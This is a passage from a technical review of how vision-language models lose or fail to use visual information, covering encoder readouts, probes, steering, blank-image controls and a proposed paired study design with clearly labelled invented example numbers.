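I(Y; V(image)) ≥ I(Y; F(V(image)))

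where I is the amount of information that the features carry about Y. The connector can't restore what the encoder has lost, and neither can the backbone. A good readout is therefore evidence that every earlier stage had the information too, provided that the decoded signal comes from the image at all. A poor readout is weaker evidence, because the information may be there in a form that the readout can't use. Readout accuracy can even rise from one stage to the next if a later part makes the information easier to extract.

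### Encoders that outperform their own VLMs

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared direct readouts of four vision encoders with the answers of VLMs built on them. The VLMs came from Karamcheti and colleagues, and each combines Vicuna v1.5 with DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP or a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The encoders stayed frozen during VLM training, so each VLM contained exactly the encoder that was tested on its own.

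The depth task came from CV-Bench. Three tasks from BLINK show a marked reference point in one picture and four labeled candidates in another. In low-level matching, both pictures show the same scene from another angle or in different light. Semantic correspondence asks for the same part of a different object, such as the left ear of another cat, and object affordance asks for a part with the same function, such as a handle. For all three, the readout picks the candidate k whose feature vector f(k) is most similar to that of the reference:

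answer = argmax over k of cos( f(reference), f(k) )

The readout for art style compares the textures of two paintings with that of a third. The readout for finding the one picture in a set that shows a different object picks the picture least similar to the others. Only the depth task needed training. Fu and colleagues trained a small decoder on other photographs to predict depth from the encoder's features, and compared the average depth inside the two boxes.

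The table averages their results over the four encoders. For the blind scores, they gave the VLMs a blank image.

| Task | Chance level | Direct readout | VLM | VLM, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 25 | 67.6 | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Object affordance | 25 | 33.4 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
| Depth | 50 | 86.2 | 64.5 | 60.5 |
| Art style | 50 | 73.1 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
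| Different object | about 32.5 | 54.3 | 31.9 | 31.0 |

The readouts beat the VLMs on every task, and the VLMs score clearly above chance only on depth. On that task, the image raises their score by only four points, from about 60%. The score without the image is close to what the Cambrian-1 models got with the wrong image, and the object names in the questions could explain it.

With a blank image, the VLMs also chose each answer option about as often as with the real one. Fu and colleagues conclude that the VLMs ignore the image and rely on the backbone's bias toward certain letters. This fits most of the results, but on art style three of the four VLMs scored 8–10 points higher with the image. A model could also choose each letter about as often with either image but still answer individual questions differently.

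The comparison favors the readouts in the matching tasks because they get the exact positions of the points and a rule for comparing them. The VLM has to understand the question, find the marks, compare the two pictures and choose the right letter, so a failure at any step widens the gap. The VLMs also received both pictures joined into one, at a height of only 224 pixels. For the task with a different object, Fu and colleagues tested three models that accept several images to check whether joining the pictures was the problem. The best, Qwen-VL, scored 43.0%, or 45.2% with a worked example, still below the worst of the four encoder readouts (48.2%).

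### Degraded features, prompts and the backbone

Fu and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap. One was that the connector or backbone degraded the features, which would make readouts worse in later layers. They repeated the readouts on the visual tokens after the connector and throughout the backbone for the three matching tasks and art style. Accuracy mostly did not drop before the last layer, where DINOv2's fell sharply on object affordance and art style. With the ImageNet encoder, later layers of the backbone gave better readouts of art style than earlier ones, yet only 53% of the VLM's answers were correct.

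Researchers tested whether the prompts were at fault by putting 1, 5 or 10 learned vectors in front of each prompt and training only those vectors on 1,000 examples of the task. Scores improved only slightly, with little or no further gain after the first one to five vectors. They should have improved much more if the prompts had been the only problem.

This left the possibility that the backbone doesn't use the features. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the backbone separately on each task. Fine-tuning the backbone gave the highest accuracy on most tasks and increased the backbone's attention to the relevant parts of the picture. The gain was smaller on the task with a different object, possibly because the training pictures were less varied than the test pictures.

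They also measured how far the mix of answers was from the mix of correct ones. If p_k is the share of a model's answers that are option k, and q_k is the share of questions for which k is correct, the total variation distance is

TV = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|

If the four options are correct equally often, a model that always answers "A" has a distance of 0.75, and a model that chooses each option equally often has a distance of 0.

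| Task | Before fine-tuning | Encoder tuned | Connector tuned | Backbone tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 0.494 | 0.500 | 0.364 | 0.121 |
| Semantic correspondence | 0.337 | 0.393 | 0.391 | 0.078 |
| Object affordance | 0.521 | 0.593 | 0.391 | 0.190 |
| Depth | 0.043 | 0.146 | 0.040 | 0.103 |
| Art style | 0.259 | 0.474 | 0.118 | 0.071 |
| Different object | 0.386 | 0.161 | 0.105 | 0.069 |

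Tuning the backbone largely removed its preference for certain letters, while tuning the encoder made the mix of answers worse on five of the six tasks. A random guesser would also have a distance near 0, so this measure supports the conclusion only when combined with the gain in accuracy. The experiment also shows where tuning helps most, which isn't necessarily where the original fault lies. Fu and colleagues describe the backbone in these VLMs as frozen during multimodal training. If so, it had never learned to use visual tokens, so it isn't surprising that tuning it helped most. But they found a similar gap between readouts and answers in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose developers had trained the encoder together with the rest of the model.

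### Whether the order of encoders changes

DINOv2 had the best direct readout on five of the six tasks, but the VLM built on it wasn't the best on any of them. The scores for depth and low-level matching show the change:

| Encoder | Depth, readout | Depth, VLM | Depth, blind | Matching, readout | Matching, VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 81.9 | 17.0 |
| ImageNet classifier | 87.0 | 64.0 | 59.3 | 71.9 | 28.7 |
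| CLIP | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 53.2 | 18.1 |
| SigLIP | 84.0 | 66.3 | 61.2 | 63.2 | 24.6 |

SigLIP moves from last place to first on depth, while DINOv2 moves from first to last on low-level matching. Fu and colleagues therefore consider it premature to conclude from VLM scores that training with captions produces the best encoders.

The new order is also unreliable. The four VLMs are within 4 points of each other on depth, and it would take a difference of nearly six points to rule out chance. On low-level matching, a score of 17% where guessing would give 25% probably reflects a bias toward the wrong answer letters. The results are good evidence that the VLM scores did not preserve the encoders' order, but not that SigLIP is better for depth inside a VLM. The image raised the depth score by 5.6 points with DINOv2 and by 5.1 with SigLIP, so ranking by this vision-blind gap would put DINOv2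 first again, but the difference is too small to be meaningful.

### Recognition, counting and position

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, placed probes after the encoder, the connector and the backbone of several VLMs. Each probe is a linear classifier trained on the average of all the feature vectors at that stage. As a check that the probes weren't simply learning the task from their training data, Chandhok and colleagues also trained them on shuffled labels. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

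| Task | Encoder | Connector | Backbone output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Pascal VOC) | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Relative position | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

For recognition and counting, the encoder and connector clearly preserve the information, and most of the loss comes later. A larger backbone reduces this loss but doesn't eliminate it. In LLaVA-NeXT, a newer version of LLaVA, the score for naming dog breeds rose from 31.0% with a 7B backbone to 49.4% with a 34B one, while the encoder probe scored about 91% with both. A language prior explains little of the written answers. Vicuna alone scored 11.6% on dog breeds and 7.7% on birds, where guessing would give 6.6%.

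The dog-breed probes had an advantage over the VLM because they were trained on labeled pictures of the same breeds. Only 0.17% of LLaVA's instruction examples concerned dog breeds, and Chandhok and colleagues suggest that the model never learned to connect the breeds' visual features with their names. The backbone may encode many facts about spaniels without having learned which visual tokens correspond to one.

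LLaVA answers questions about relative position more accurately than the probe of its encoder does. The pictures are synthetic, with objects placed at random, and the Vicuna backbone scored only 25.6% without them, against a chance level of 25%. LLaVA's 63% must therefore come from the picture, which reaches the backbone only through the encoder. This means the encoder had more information about position than the probe could extract, whereas Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses the information and the backbone partly makes up for it.

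The probe's design could explain why it missed this. Averaging the feature vectors removes much of the information about where each one came from, and the probe also doesn't receive the question. A picture of a dog to the left of a cat also shows a cat to the right of a dog, so a classifier without the question can distinguish horizontal from vertical arrangements but has to guess between left and right, or above and below. That would give 50% accuracy, and all seven encoder probes that Chandhok and colleagues tested scored between 47% and 51%. Their position results are therefore poor evidence that the encoder loses position information.

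### Slant from texture

*Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) used a task that models can hardly answer from world knowledge. Each picture shows two flat surfaces covered in polka dots and joined in a fold, and the only clue to their slant is how the dots change in size and shape. The model must estimate the angle and say whether the fold points toward or away from the viewer.

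The models kept giving the same few angles, most often 0° or ±45°. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave only three different answers to 400 pictures and was wrong by 48.3° on average. Twelve newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, had the same problem. The models were also close to chance on the direction of the fold, so the difficulty isn't just in expressing an exact number.

Linear probes on the averaged visual tokens did much better. Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues measured them by

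R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true slant, ŷ the predicted slant and ȳ the average slant. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. After the connector, R² was 0.83 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.89 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.89 in PaliGemma-3B. For the 12 recent models' own answers, it was never above 0.16. The fourth model they probed, Chameleon-7B, processes images and text in a single network from the start. Its R² stayed above 0.9 up to the second-to-last layer but was only 0.065 in the last, which is consistent with the final step toward producing words discarding the slant.

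Switching off any single attention head, one of the units that move information between tokens, didn't solve the problem in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Fine-tuning the model's attention weights for 100 epochs reduced the average error to 4.7°, although the answers still clustered around certain values. The linear probe on the original model's visual tokens had an average error of 14.5°, so the tuned model evidently extracted more than the probe did. This again shows that a simple readout can underestimate what the features contain.

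### When the backbone makes up for weak features

In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested three VLMs with CLIP encoders on identifying parts of objects. They deliberately weakened the visual features by switching off self-attention, the mechanism by which each patch's vector takes in information from other patches. Without it, the vector for a small patch of brown fur contains little information about whether the fur belongs to an ear or a tail.

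When its features were intact, the encoder already provided usable information about the object parts. When the encoder supplied less context, the backbone could make up for some of the loss by combining information across the visual tokens. Takishita and colleagues describe this as an adaptive division of labor. This is consistent with the rule that later parts of a model can't restore lost information, because the surrounding patches were still in the input. The backbone can also fill in missing details based on what usually goes together, but then part of the answer comes from a language prior.

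If a backbone can partly compensate for a poor encoder, two VLMs may get similar scores even though their encoders differ a lot, which makes the encoders hard to compare. The studies of depth, matching and slant found the opposite problem, that backbones failed to use good features.

### Why the studies disagree about the bottleneck

The tasks differ in how easily language can express the answer. Object parts have common names that appear in captions. But captions and questions usually teach a VLM little about matching two unlabeled points or reporting a slant in degrees. The amount of relevant training probably also matters. About 35% of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data concerns spatial relations, the only task in the table from Chandhok and colleagues on which the model's answers scored higher than the probes.

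The age of the models also matters. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B on the same BLINK matching tasks. It scored 66.9% on low-level matching, compared with 17–29% for the VLMs studied by Fu and colleagues, but only 36.7% on semantic correspondence. Not all VLMs, then, perform near chance on low-level matching, but semantic matching remains hard.

Zhang also separated two kinds of readout. One is given the marked locations, like those that Fu and colleagues used. The other is a probe at the position where the model produces its answer, so it can use only the information that has reached that position. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on larger sets of four-option questions.

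| Task | Model's answer | Probe at the answer position | Readout with known locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching copies of abstract shapes | 41 | 64 | 100 |
| Matching points in the same scene | 77 | 80 | 86 |
| Matching parts of different objects | 44 | 43 | 60 |

The perfect score on copied shapes means little, since the matching shapes have identical pixels and any readout given their locations can compare them. The 64% is more informative because it shows that the result of the comparison often reaches the answer position without affecting the answer. Correcting for the model's preference for certain letters did not remove this gap. For parts of different objects, the visual tokens contain the information, but it never reaches the answer position. A readout given the locations would lead to the same diagnosis in both cases, that the model doesn't use its encoder's output.

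In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang found 32 attention heads that compare the two images. Training only these heads' query and key weights (about 0.02% of the model's parameters) on 2,000 examples raised accuracy on parts of different objects from 43.0% to 71.2% without changing the encoder. Training random heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so the choice of heads mattered much less than training on the task. Either way, the original encoder was good enough for a much higher score. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reports that masking the image to highlight the regions the model's deeper layers attend to can improve accuracy even without training.

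None of these experiments found the connector to be the main problem. In LLaVA-1.5, it lowered the dog-breed probe's score by only three points, and in the slant study it preserved at least 95% of the information from the encoder's late layers. But most of these connectors were simple. The resampler's low vision-centric scores in *Cambrian-1* suggest that a connector that compresses the image more heavily can lose information.

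### What an encoder ranking measures

The simple model of a benchmark score can include this problem. Suppose that an encoder's features are sufficient for a fraction e of the questions that need the image, and that the backbone succeeds in using them on a fraction r of those. On the rest it guesses, with a chance g of being right. Its accuracy on questions that need the image is then

v = e·r + (1 − e·r)·g

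Say that encoder A has e = 0.8 and encoder B has e = 0.6, but the backbone can use A's features only 40% of the time and B's 60% of the time. With four options, the VLMs score

encoder A: 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.25 = 0.49

encoder B: 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.52

Encoder B ranks first, although encoder A preserves more information. Removing questions that can be answered without the image can't correct this, because every question in the example already needs the image. A design-space study that ranks encoders by VLM answers may therefore be measuring how well its backbone uses each encoder's output after a particular amount of training.

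This could partly explain why DINOv2 does worse than CLIP in such studies. CLIP's training on captions may make its features easier for a language model to use, which would fit with DINOv2 catching up with CLIP on vision-centric benchmarks after more training in *Cambrian-1*. But this can't explain all of CLIP's lead, which is largest in reading text, and none of the six tasks that Fu and colleagues used involves reading text. At least some of that lead comes from the encoder itself, since Liu and colleagues found that CLIP was better at separating letters even without a backbone.

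A user choosing between finished models has little reason to care where visual information is lost, because information that never affects an answer is of no use to them. The VLM's score is the right measure for that choice, provided that the benchmark resembles the user's questions. But design-space studies are supposed to guide the construction of other models. Developers may combine the winning encoder with a stronger backbone or train it for longer, and r could then change for each encoder. They may also replace an encoder when a little more training of the backbone would have helped more, as it did with Qwen3-VL-8B.

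Direct readouts don't rank encoders neutrally either. Cosine similarity may suit DINOv2's features better than CLIP's, and the best layer differs by task. In Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, for example, the slant probe peaked at an R² of 0.88 about halfway through and fell to 0.77 by the last layer. A design-space study could run several kinds of readout on each variant and report the results alongside the normal and blind scores. If one encoder leads in both the readouts and the VLM's answers, its lead probably comes from better visual features. If it leads only in the answers, the researchers should repeat the comparison with another backbone or more training before recommending that encoder for other models.

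## Checking that an internal finding depends on the image

A readout can show where a VLM loses visual information only if that information came from the image. A probe may predict the right answer from a model's activations because the question's wording reveals it. Researchers can check for this with a blank-image control, repeating the measurement with a gray blank or an unrelated picture.

### An above/below signal that doesn't need the image

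*Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows why the control matters. The researchers sorted 1,047 questions from ViewSpatial-Bench into three groups: left/right, above/below and front/back. The questions ask where one object is relative to another from the camera's perspective, and each has two options, so guessing would score 50%. For each group, they trained a probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at the position where the model produces its answer.

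| Direction | Questions | Probe | Model's answer, real image | Model's answer, gray blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right | 518 | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above/below | 376 | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| Front/back | 153 | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 |

Above/below has the best probe accuracy, but the model's answers are not far above chance. This looks like knowledge that the model has and doesn't use. Liao and colleagues tested that idea by *steering*, which means adding or amplifying a direction in a model's activations to see whether its answers change. They picked the 64 neurons that best separated "above" from "below" in a group of neighboring layers, and changed the output of those layers to

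h ← h + γ ( Σ sign(d_i) a_i ) u

Here a_i is the activity of neuron i, the sign of d_i shows which of the two answers the neuron favors, u is the direction that separates the answers, and γ sets the strength of the intervention. With γ = 2, accuracy on above/below questions rose from 59% to 79%, while left/right accuracy barely changed. The same intervention in early layers had no effect. A researcher could easily have published these results as evidence that the method recovers visual knowledge without training.

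Replacing the picture with a gray blank showed that steering had amplified a language prior. Before steering, the model answered above/below questions as accurately with the blank as with the picture. Steering then raised its accuracy by 19 points with the blank, compared with 21 with the picture.

Liao and colleagues describe this prior as a habit of answering "above". With the picture, the model got about 99% of the "above" questions right and 40% of the "below" questions. Since only 31% of the answers were "above", the overall accuracy was

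0.31 × 99 + 0.69 × 40 = 58%

while the *balanced accuracy*, the plain average of the two figures, was 70%. But a model that always answered "above" would have a balanced accuracy of only 50%, and Qwen's was 70% with the gray blank too. It must therefore get something from the question itself, probably from the names of the objects, as with the books and bookcases in CV-Bench. Steering raised the blind balanced accuracy by another 12 points, to about 82%.

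It is less clear what the probe detected. Liao and colleagues attribute its 94% accuracy to the same prior, but they don't report its accuracy with the gray blank. If accuracy stayed at 94%, the text would be enough to explain it. If accuracy fell, the activations would contain visual information about above and below that the model doesn't use in its answers. They also tried values of γ on the questions they report scores for, which may have made both gains look larger but doesn't explain why the gains are nearly equal.

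### When the image makes the answers worse

Left/right accuracy fell from 82% to 49% without the image. The control can therefore detect dependence on the image, so the unchanged above/below score isn't just the result of a weak test.

On front/back questions, the model scored 31% with the picture, far below chance, and 45% without it, which is close to chance for 153 questions. The vision-blind gap is therefore about −14 points. The model evidently uses the picture but tends to get the wrong answer from it. Replacing "front" and "back" with "closer" and "farther" left the score below chance.

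Qwen2.5-VL-7B doesn't have this problem with depth in general. It scored 99.5% on front/behind questions about objects on a table, and 72.8% on another benchmark's questions about which object is closer to the camera. With mismatched images, both scores fell to about 49%. Liao and colleagues suspect that the model learned a different convention for front and back than the one ViewSpatial-Bench uses.

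### Mismatched images and thirteen more models

A gray blank is an unusual input, so Liao and colleagues also tried an image from another question about the same direction and the correct image with its patches scrambled. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Direction | Right image | Gray blank | Mismatched image | Scrambled image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right | 82.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 54.1 |
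| Above/below | 69.8 | 70.3 | 68.6 | 60.5 |
| Front/back | 31.6 | 46.3 | 45.7 | 48.9 |

The mismatched image gives almost the same results as the gray blank. On above/below questions, Qwen does about as well with the mismatched image as with the correct one. The scrambled image lowers that score by nine points, more than chance would explain, so the answers depend at least somewhat on what is in the image, even though the correct image doesn't improve them.

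Liao and colleagues then tested thirteen more VLMs, bringing the total to fourteen. The models have between 2 and 27 billion parameters and use language backbones from six families. They report the same pattern in every model capable of the task: left/right depends on the image, above/below comes from a prior, and front/back is at or below chance. They count only SmolVLM as too weak for the task, although Gemma-3-4B and SpaceQwen also scored about 50% on left/right.

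The above/below claim is the hardest to check across models because the scores for all fourteen are listed only with the right image. On these questions, Qwen3-VL-8B has a balanced accuracy of 94.6% and InternVL3-14B has 90%. A language prior could in principle produce scores this high, given that Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached about 82% blind after steering. The stronger models could instead be using the image, and we can't tell which without their blind scores.

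### False universality

Interpretability researchers tend to trust a finding more when it recurs in many models. However, the above/below result suggests that a probe may work equally well on VLMs with CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 encoders because the VLMs share a language prior. In such a case of *false universality*, the shared signal is not evidence about vision, so it does not show that all three encoders supply the information or that the VLMs process it in a similar way.

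Liao and colleagues compared finished models, so applying their result to design-space studies is an inference. If anything, the risk should be greater in those studies, because all the variants in an encoder comparison start from the same language backbone, train on the same text and answer the same questions. Any signal that the backbone can compute from the objects' names should appear in every variant, including one with an almost useless encoder such as SAM. A researcher who compared only probe accuracies would conclude that the choice of encoder doesn't affect how VLMs represent above and below.

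The opposite error is also possible. When variants differ in their backbones, a better language prior can raise both probe and answer accuracy, which may make it look as if the new backbone improved the model's spatial representations.

Liao and colleagues conclude that the backbone largely determines which directions depend on the image. They base this on LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-8B, which they say show the same pattern and share a Qwen2-7B backbone but have different encoders. However, the two models' balanced accuracies on above/below differ considerably, at 66.6% and 89.5% respectively. The models may also have different backbones, since *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists InternVL3-8B as a Qwen2.5-7B model.

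### Findings that do depend on the image

A mechanism in the backbone can still depend on the image. Park and colleagues looked for attention heads that find the object a question refers to. They asked models to draw a box around a described object and scored each head by how much it attended to the visual tokens inside the correct box. Switching off the 20 highest-scoring heads, about 2% of the total, ruined the models' ability to place the box, while switching off 20 random heads had little effect.

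They then switched off heads in one VLM at the positions found in another VLM with the same backbone but a different encoder. Magma-8B's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 0%, and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B's from 85.8% to 5.8%. A language prior is unlikely to explain these drops, because a predicted box had to overlap well with the true one, and a description alone rarely reveals where in a picture something is. Switching off the heads also lowered CV-Bench scores by 12–22 points in the four models tested. So a finding that follows the backbone doesn't necessarily come from language.

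Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, applied the blank-image control to a steering result directly. Their questions ask which quarter of a picture an object is in. They averaged the activations at the object's name for each quarter, and moved a new example toward another quarter's average:

h ← h + α ( C_target − C_source )

The test compared how often this produced the target answer with how often a random change of the same size did. With the original pictures, the difference was about 16 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 17 in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. With a gray canvas, it was within 4 points of zero in both. This check used only 20 examples per quarter, but its result clearly differs from the above/below result of Liao and colleagues. In a related test by Wang and Xu, steering between left and right also worked much better than steering between above and below.

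The random change that Wang and Xu used as a baseline shows that the direction matters, but it can't replace the blank image, because a direction that encodes a language prior would also beat a random one. *LIFE-VLR* (2026) combines the two ideas. It steers the model with a signal from the right image, a signal from a mismatched image or a random direction of equal strength, and compares the accuracy. The signal from the right image gave the highest accuracy at all nine strengths tested on 512 GQA questions.

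The control can also show that a model's mistakes come from the image. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) examines models that wrongly agree that an object has some attribute. The models' preference for "yes" with the real image explained individual errors better than their preference for "yes" with a gray one, so not all of these errors came from language alone.

### Decoding blind answering from activations

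In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect from a VLM's activations whether it was answering from text even though it had the right image. They asked VLMs the same question with and without the image. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labeled the with-image response "mirage-like". If the model without the image said that it couldn't answer, they labeled the with-image response "non-mirage-like".

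A classifier could easily predict these labels from the topic or style of the question alone. So the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for cases in which some versions produced a mirage-like response and others did not. The resulting pairs have the same image and almost the same question, and guessing would score 50% on them. The researchers trained linear probes on these pairs and, for comparison, a simple classifier that received only the words of the response.

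| Model and method | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, probe | 75.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, words only | 61.9 | 57.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, probe | 72.0 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, words only | 59.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 |

The probes do better than the words in every case, but sometimes by only one to three points, and each probe score is the best result from three ways of averaging the activations. The evidence is strongest on VQA-RAD.

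Another probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached 97.4% on VQA-RAD for Ovis. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the labels depend on whether the two responses resemble each other, and the activations come partly from the text of those responses. When one response describes an X-ray and the other is an apology for the missing X-ray, it is unsurprising that the activations differ a lot.

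Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that two different processes lead to blind answers. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, the text prompts it to form a false visual representation. To estimate how much the text helps, they compare the probability of the correct answer a\* given the question Q with its probability given an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?":

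PHI = log p(a\* | Q) − log p(a\* | empty prompt)

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, meaning the question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the question made the correct answer less probable, although many responses were still mirage-like. This fits the idea of a second process but doesn't demonstrate it, and Ben-Levi and colleagues call the idea a hypothesis.

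The labels are also only a proxy for whether the model used the image. A model may give the same answer with and without the image because the image confirmed its guess. The researchers found no signal in the encoder or connector, which come before the backbone, but both responses in a pair have the same image, so the encoder's output is the same for both.

### When support weakens but the answer stays the same

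Accuracy can hide a change inside the model, because an answer counts as correct however narrowly it wins. Lan and colleagues measured the margin between the two answers to a yes/no question:

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

One experiment used 149 POPE questions about objects that were in the picture. The object was blacked out, a box around it was blacked out, or an image generator replaced it with something else.

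| Picture | Average margin | Average probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.56 | 0.93 |
| Object blacked out | 2.20 | 0.77 |
| Box around the object blacked out | 1.14 | 0.61 |
| Object replaced | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| No image | −0.14 | 0.47 |

Blacking out the object halved the margin, but most answers stayed the same. Across all of POPE's "yes" questions in the study, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" 90% of the time, down from 96% with the original pictures. This may be partly because a black patch shaped like a baseball glove still looks like a baseball glove. Shape can't explain the results for replaced objects, where the right answer was "no" and six models answered "yes" to between 27% and 63% of the questions.

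The margin without an image is close to zero, so the remaining support came mainly from the rest of the scene and not from a language prior. Comparing encoders by accuracy alone could therefore miss that one of them supplies much weaker evidence about the object itself. But margins aren't directly comparable between designs, because some models are more confident overall than others. It is safer to compare how far each model's margin falls when its image changes.

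### A paired design

A study that pairs benchmark scores with analyses of internals could guard against these problems by using the same controls for both. In the smallest useful version, researchers train all four combinations of two encoders and two backbones with one recipe, then test each with the right image, a mismatched image and a blank one. They need two backbones to tell whether an internal finding depends on the encoder or the backbone. The family of nine models that Krojer and colleagues built already has this structure.

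The numbers in the next two tables are invented. They assume 1,000 two-option questions of each type.

| Encoder and backbone (invented scores) | Left/right: right image | Mismatched | Blank | Above/below: right image | Mismatched | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with P | 80 | 50 | 51 | 70 | 68 | 69 |
| B with P | 70 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| A with Q | 84 | 51 | 50 | 82 | 80 | 81 |
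| B with Q | 73 | 49 | 51 | 81 | 81 | 80 |

Encoder B with backbone Q has a higher average score with the right image (77) than encoder A with backbone P (75). But its average vision-blind gap is only 11.5 points, compared with 15 for A with P, because much of its score comes from Q's better guesses about above and below. With mismatched images instead of blanks, the gaps are 12 and 16, so A with P has the larger gap with either replacement.

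Comparing gaps has a price. With backbone P, encoder A leads by 10 points on left/right questions with the right image, and the standard error of that difference is 1.9 points if we compare total scores. The lead in the vision-blind gap is

(80 − 51) − (70 − 50) = 9

with a standard error of about 3 points, because it combines four uncertain scores instead of two. When two variants have the same backbone and nearly equal blind scores, the ordinary difference is the more sensitive measure. The gaps matter most when the backbones differ or when training has changed how the variants use text.

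The researchers would then run their probes and steering under the same three conditions. With backbone P, the results might look like this:

| Measurement (invented results) | Encoder | Right image | Mismatched | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right probe accuracy | A | 86 | 53 | 51 |
| Left/right probe accuracy | B | 75 | 52 | 52 |
| Above/below probe accuracy | A | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| Above/below probe accuracy | B | 90 | 89 | 89 |
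| Above/below gain from steering | A | +12 | +11 | +11 |
| Above/below gain from steering | B | +12 | +12 | +11 |

The above/below signal is strong, steerable and common to both encoders, but the other columns show that it remains without the right image, so it is a case of false universality. If the study had tested only with the right image, this would have looked like its best finding. The left/right signal is weaker, but it disappears without the right image and differs between the encoders, so it could help explain the difference in score.

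A probe trained with real images may fail on blank ones only because the activations differ from those it was trained on, so researchers should also train a new probe for each condition. They should also make sure that no pair of objects appears in both the training and test questions. Otherwise, the probe can learn, for example, that a lamp is usually above a table.

Results should also be reported separately for each type of question. Averaging the results for left/right and above/below questions would suggest a moderate dependence on the image, which neither type has.

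### Splitting the questions with an outside model

A second split separates questions by whether they can be answered without the image. The compared models shouldn't do the sorting, for the same reason they shouldn't do the filtering. Researchers can instead train a separate model for each backbone only on blank images, use it to sort the questions, and report results for both groups instead of discarding one.

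Questions that the outside model confidently gets wrong are especially useful, because a probe can distinguish the prior's answer from the image's only when the two differ. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this kind, using pictures altered so that the true number of things differs from the familiar one. Probes found both numbers in the activations of Qwen models, but the later layers increasingly favored the familiar number. In 62.5% of the cases where the 7B model answered with the familiar number, a probe on at least one middle layer had favored the true one.

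### What different results would mean

Each combination of results supports a different conclusion. A result "falls" if it drops toward chance with both the mismatched and the blank image.

| Answers without the right image | Internal signal without the right image | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy falls | falls | The signal depends on the image and may contribute to the answers. |
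| accuracy stays the same | stays the same | A language prior is enough to explain both. |
| accuracy stays the same | falls | The model has visual information that doesn't improve its answers. |
| accuracy falls | stays the same | The answers depend on the image, but this signal doesn't explain why. |
| accuracy rises | falls | The model uses the image in a way that leads to wrong answers. |

If the mismatched and blank images give different results, the choice of replacement affects the measurement, and none of these conclusions is reliable. In the first row, steering that works only with the right image would be further evidence that the signal contributes to the answers.

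After this check, the designs can be compared, but only on signals that depend on the image. If such a signal appears in all four models, a shared visual mechanism is plausible. If it appears only with encoder A, with either backbone, the encoder is probably responsible. If it appears only with backbone Q, that backbone may be better at using what both encoders supply.

### Cost and limits

The extra tests take little compute. Wang and Xu report that steering a 7B or 8B model at one layer, with one prompt and at one position, took 20–40 minutes on a single GPU. Doing this for four models and three kinds of image would take four to eight GPU-hours. The largest use of compute is training the models, including the extra ones that see only blank images and any repeated runs.

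Even with a complete set of results, a signal that depends on the image may not represent what the researcher thinks it does. For example, a depth probe might detect only the positions of the boxes, as the picture rules for CV-Bench do, and that signal would also disappear with a blank image.

Equal results with and without the image don't prove that the model ignores it. Questions on which the text and the image disagree help test whether it does, but the model may treat ordinary questions differently.

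Some of the prior may also be in the encoder. CLIP learned from captions, so its features for a picture of a kitchen may reflect what people usually write about kitchens. A blank image removes these associations along with everything else the encoder supplies, so a researcher using this control would count them as visual information.

Finally, a study of two encoders and two backbones can find a counterexample to a general claim, but it can't prove that the claim holds for all models. Two of each is also too few for fine comparisons. In the invented example, encoder A's lead in the left/right gap is 9 points with backbone P and 12 with backbone Q. The 3-point difference has a standard error of about 4, so even 1,000 questions aren't enough to tell whether part of A's advantage depends on the backbone.
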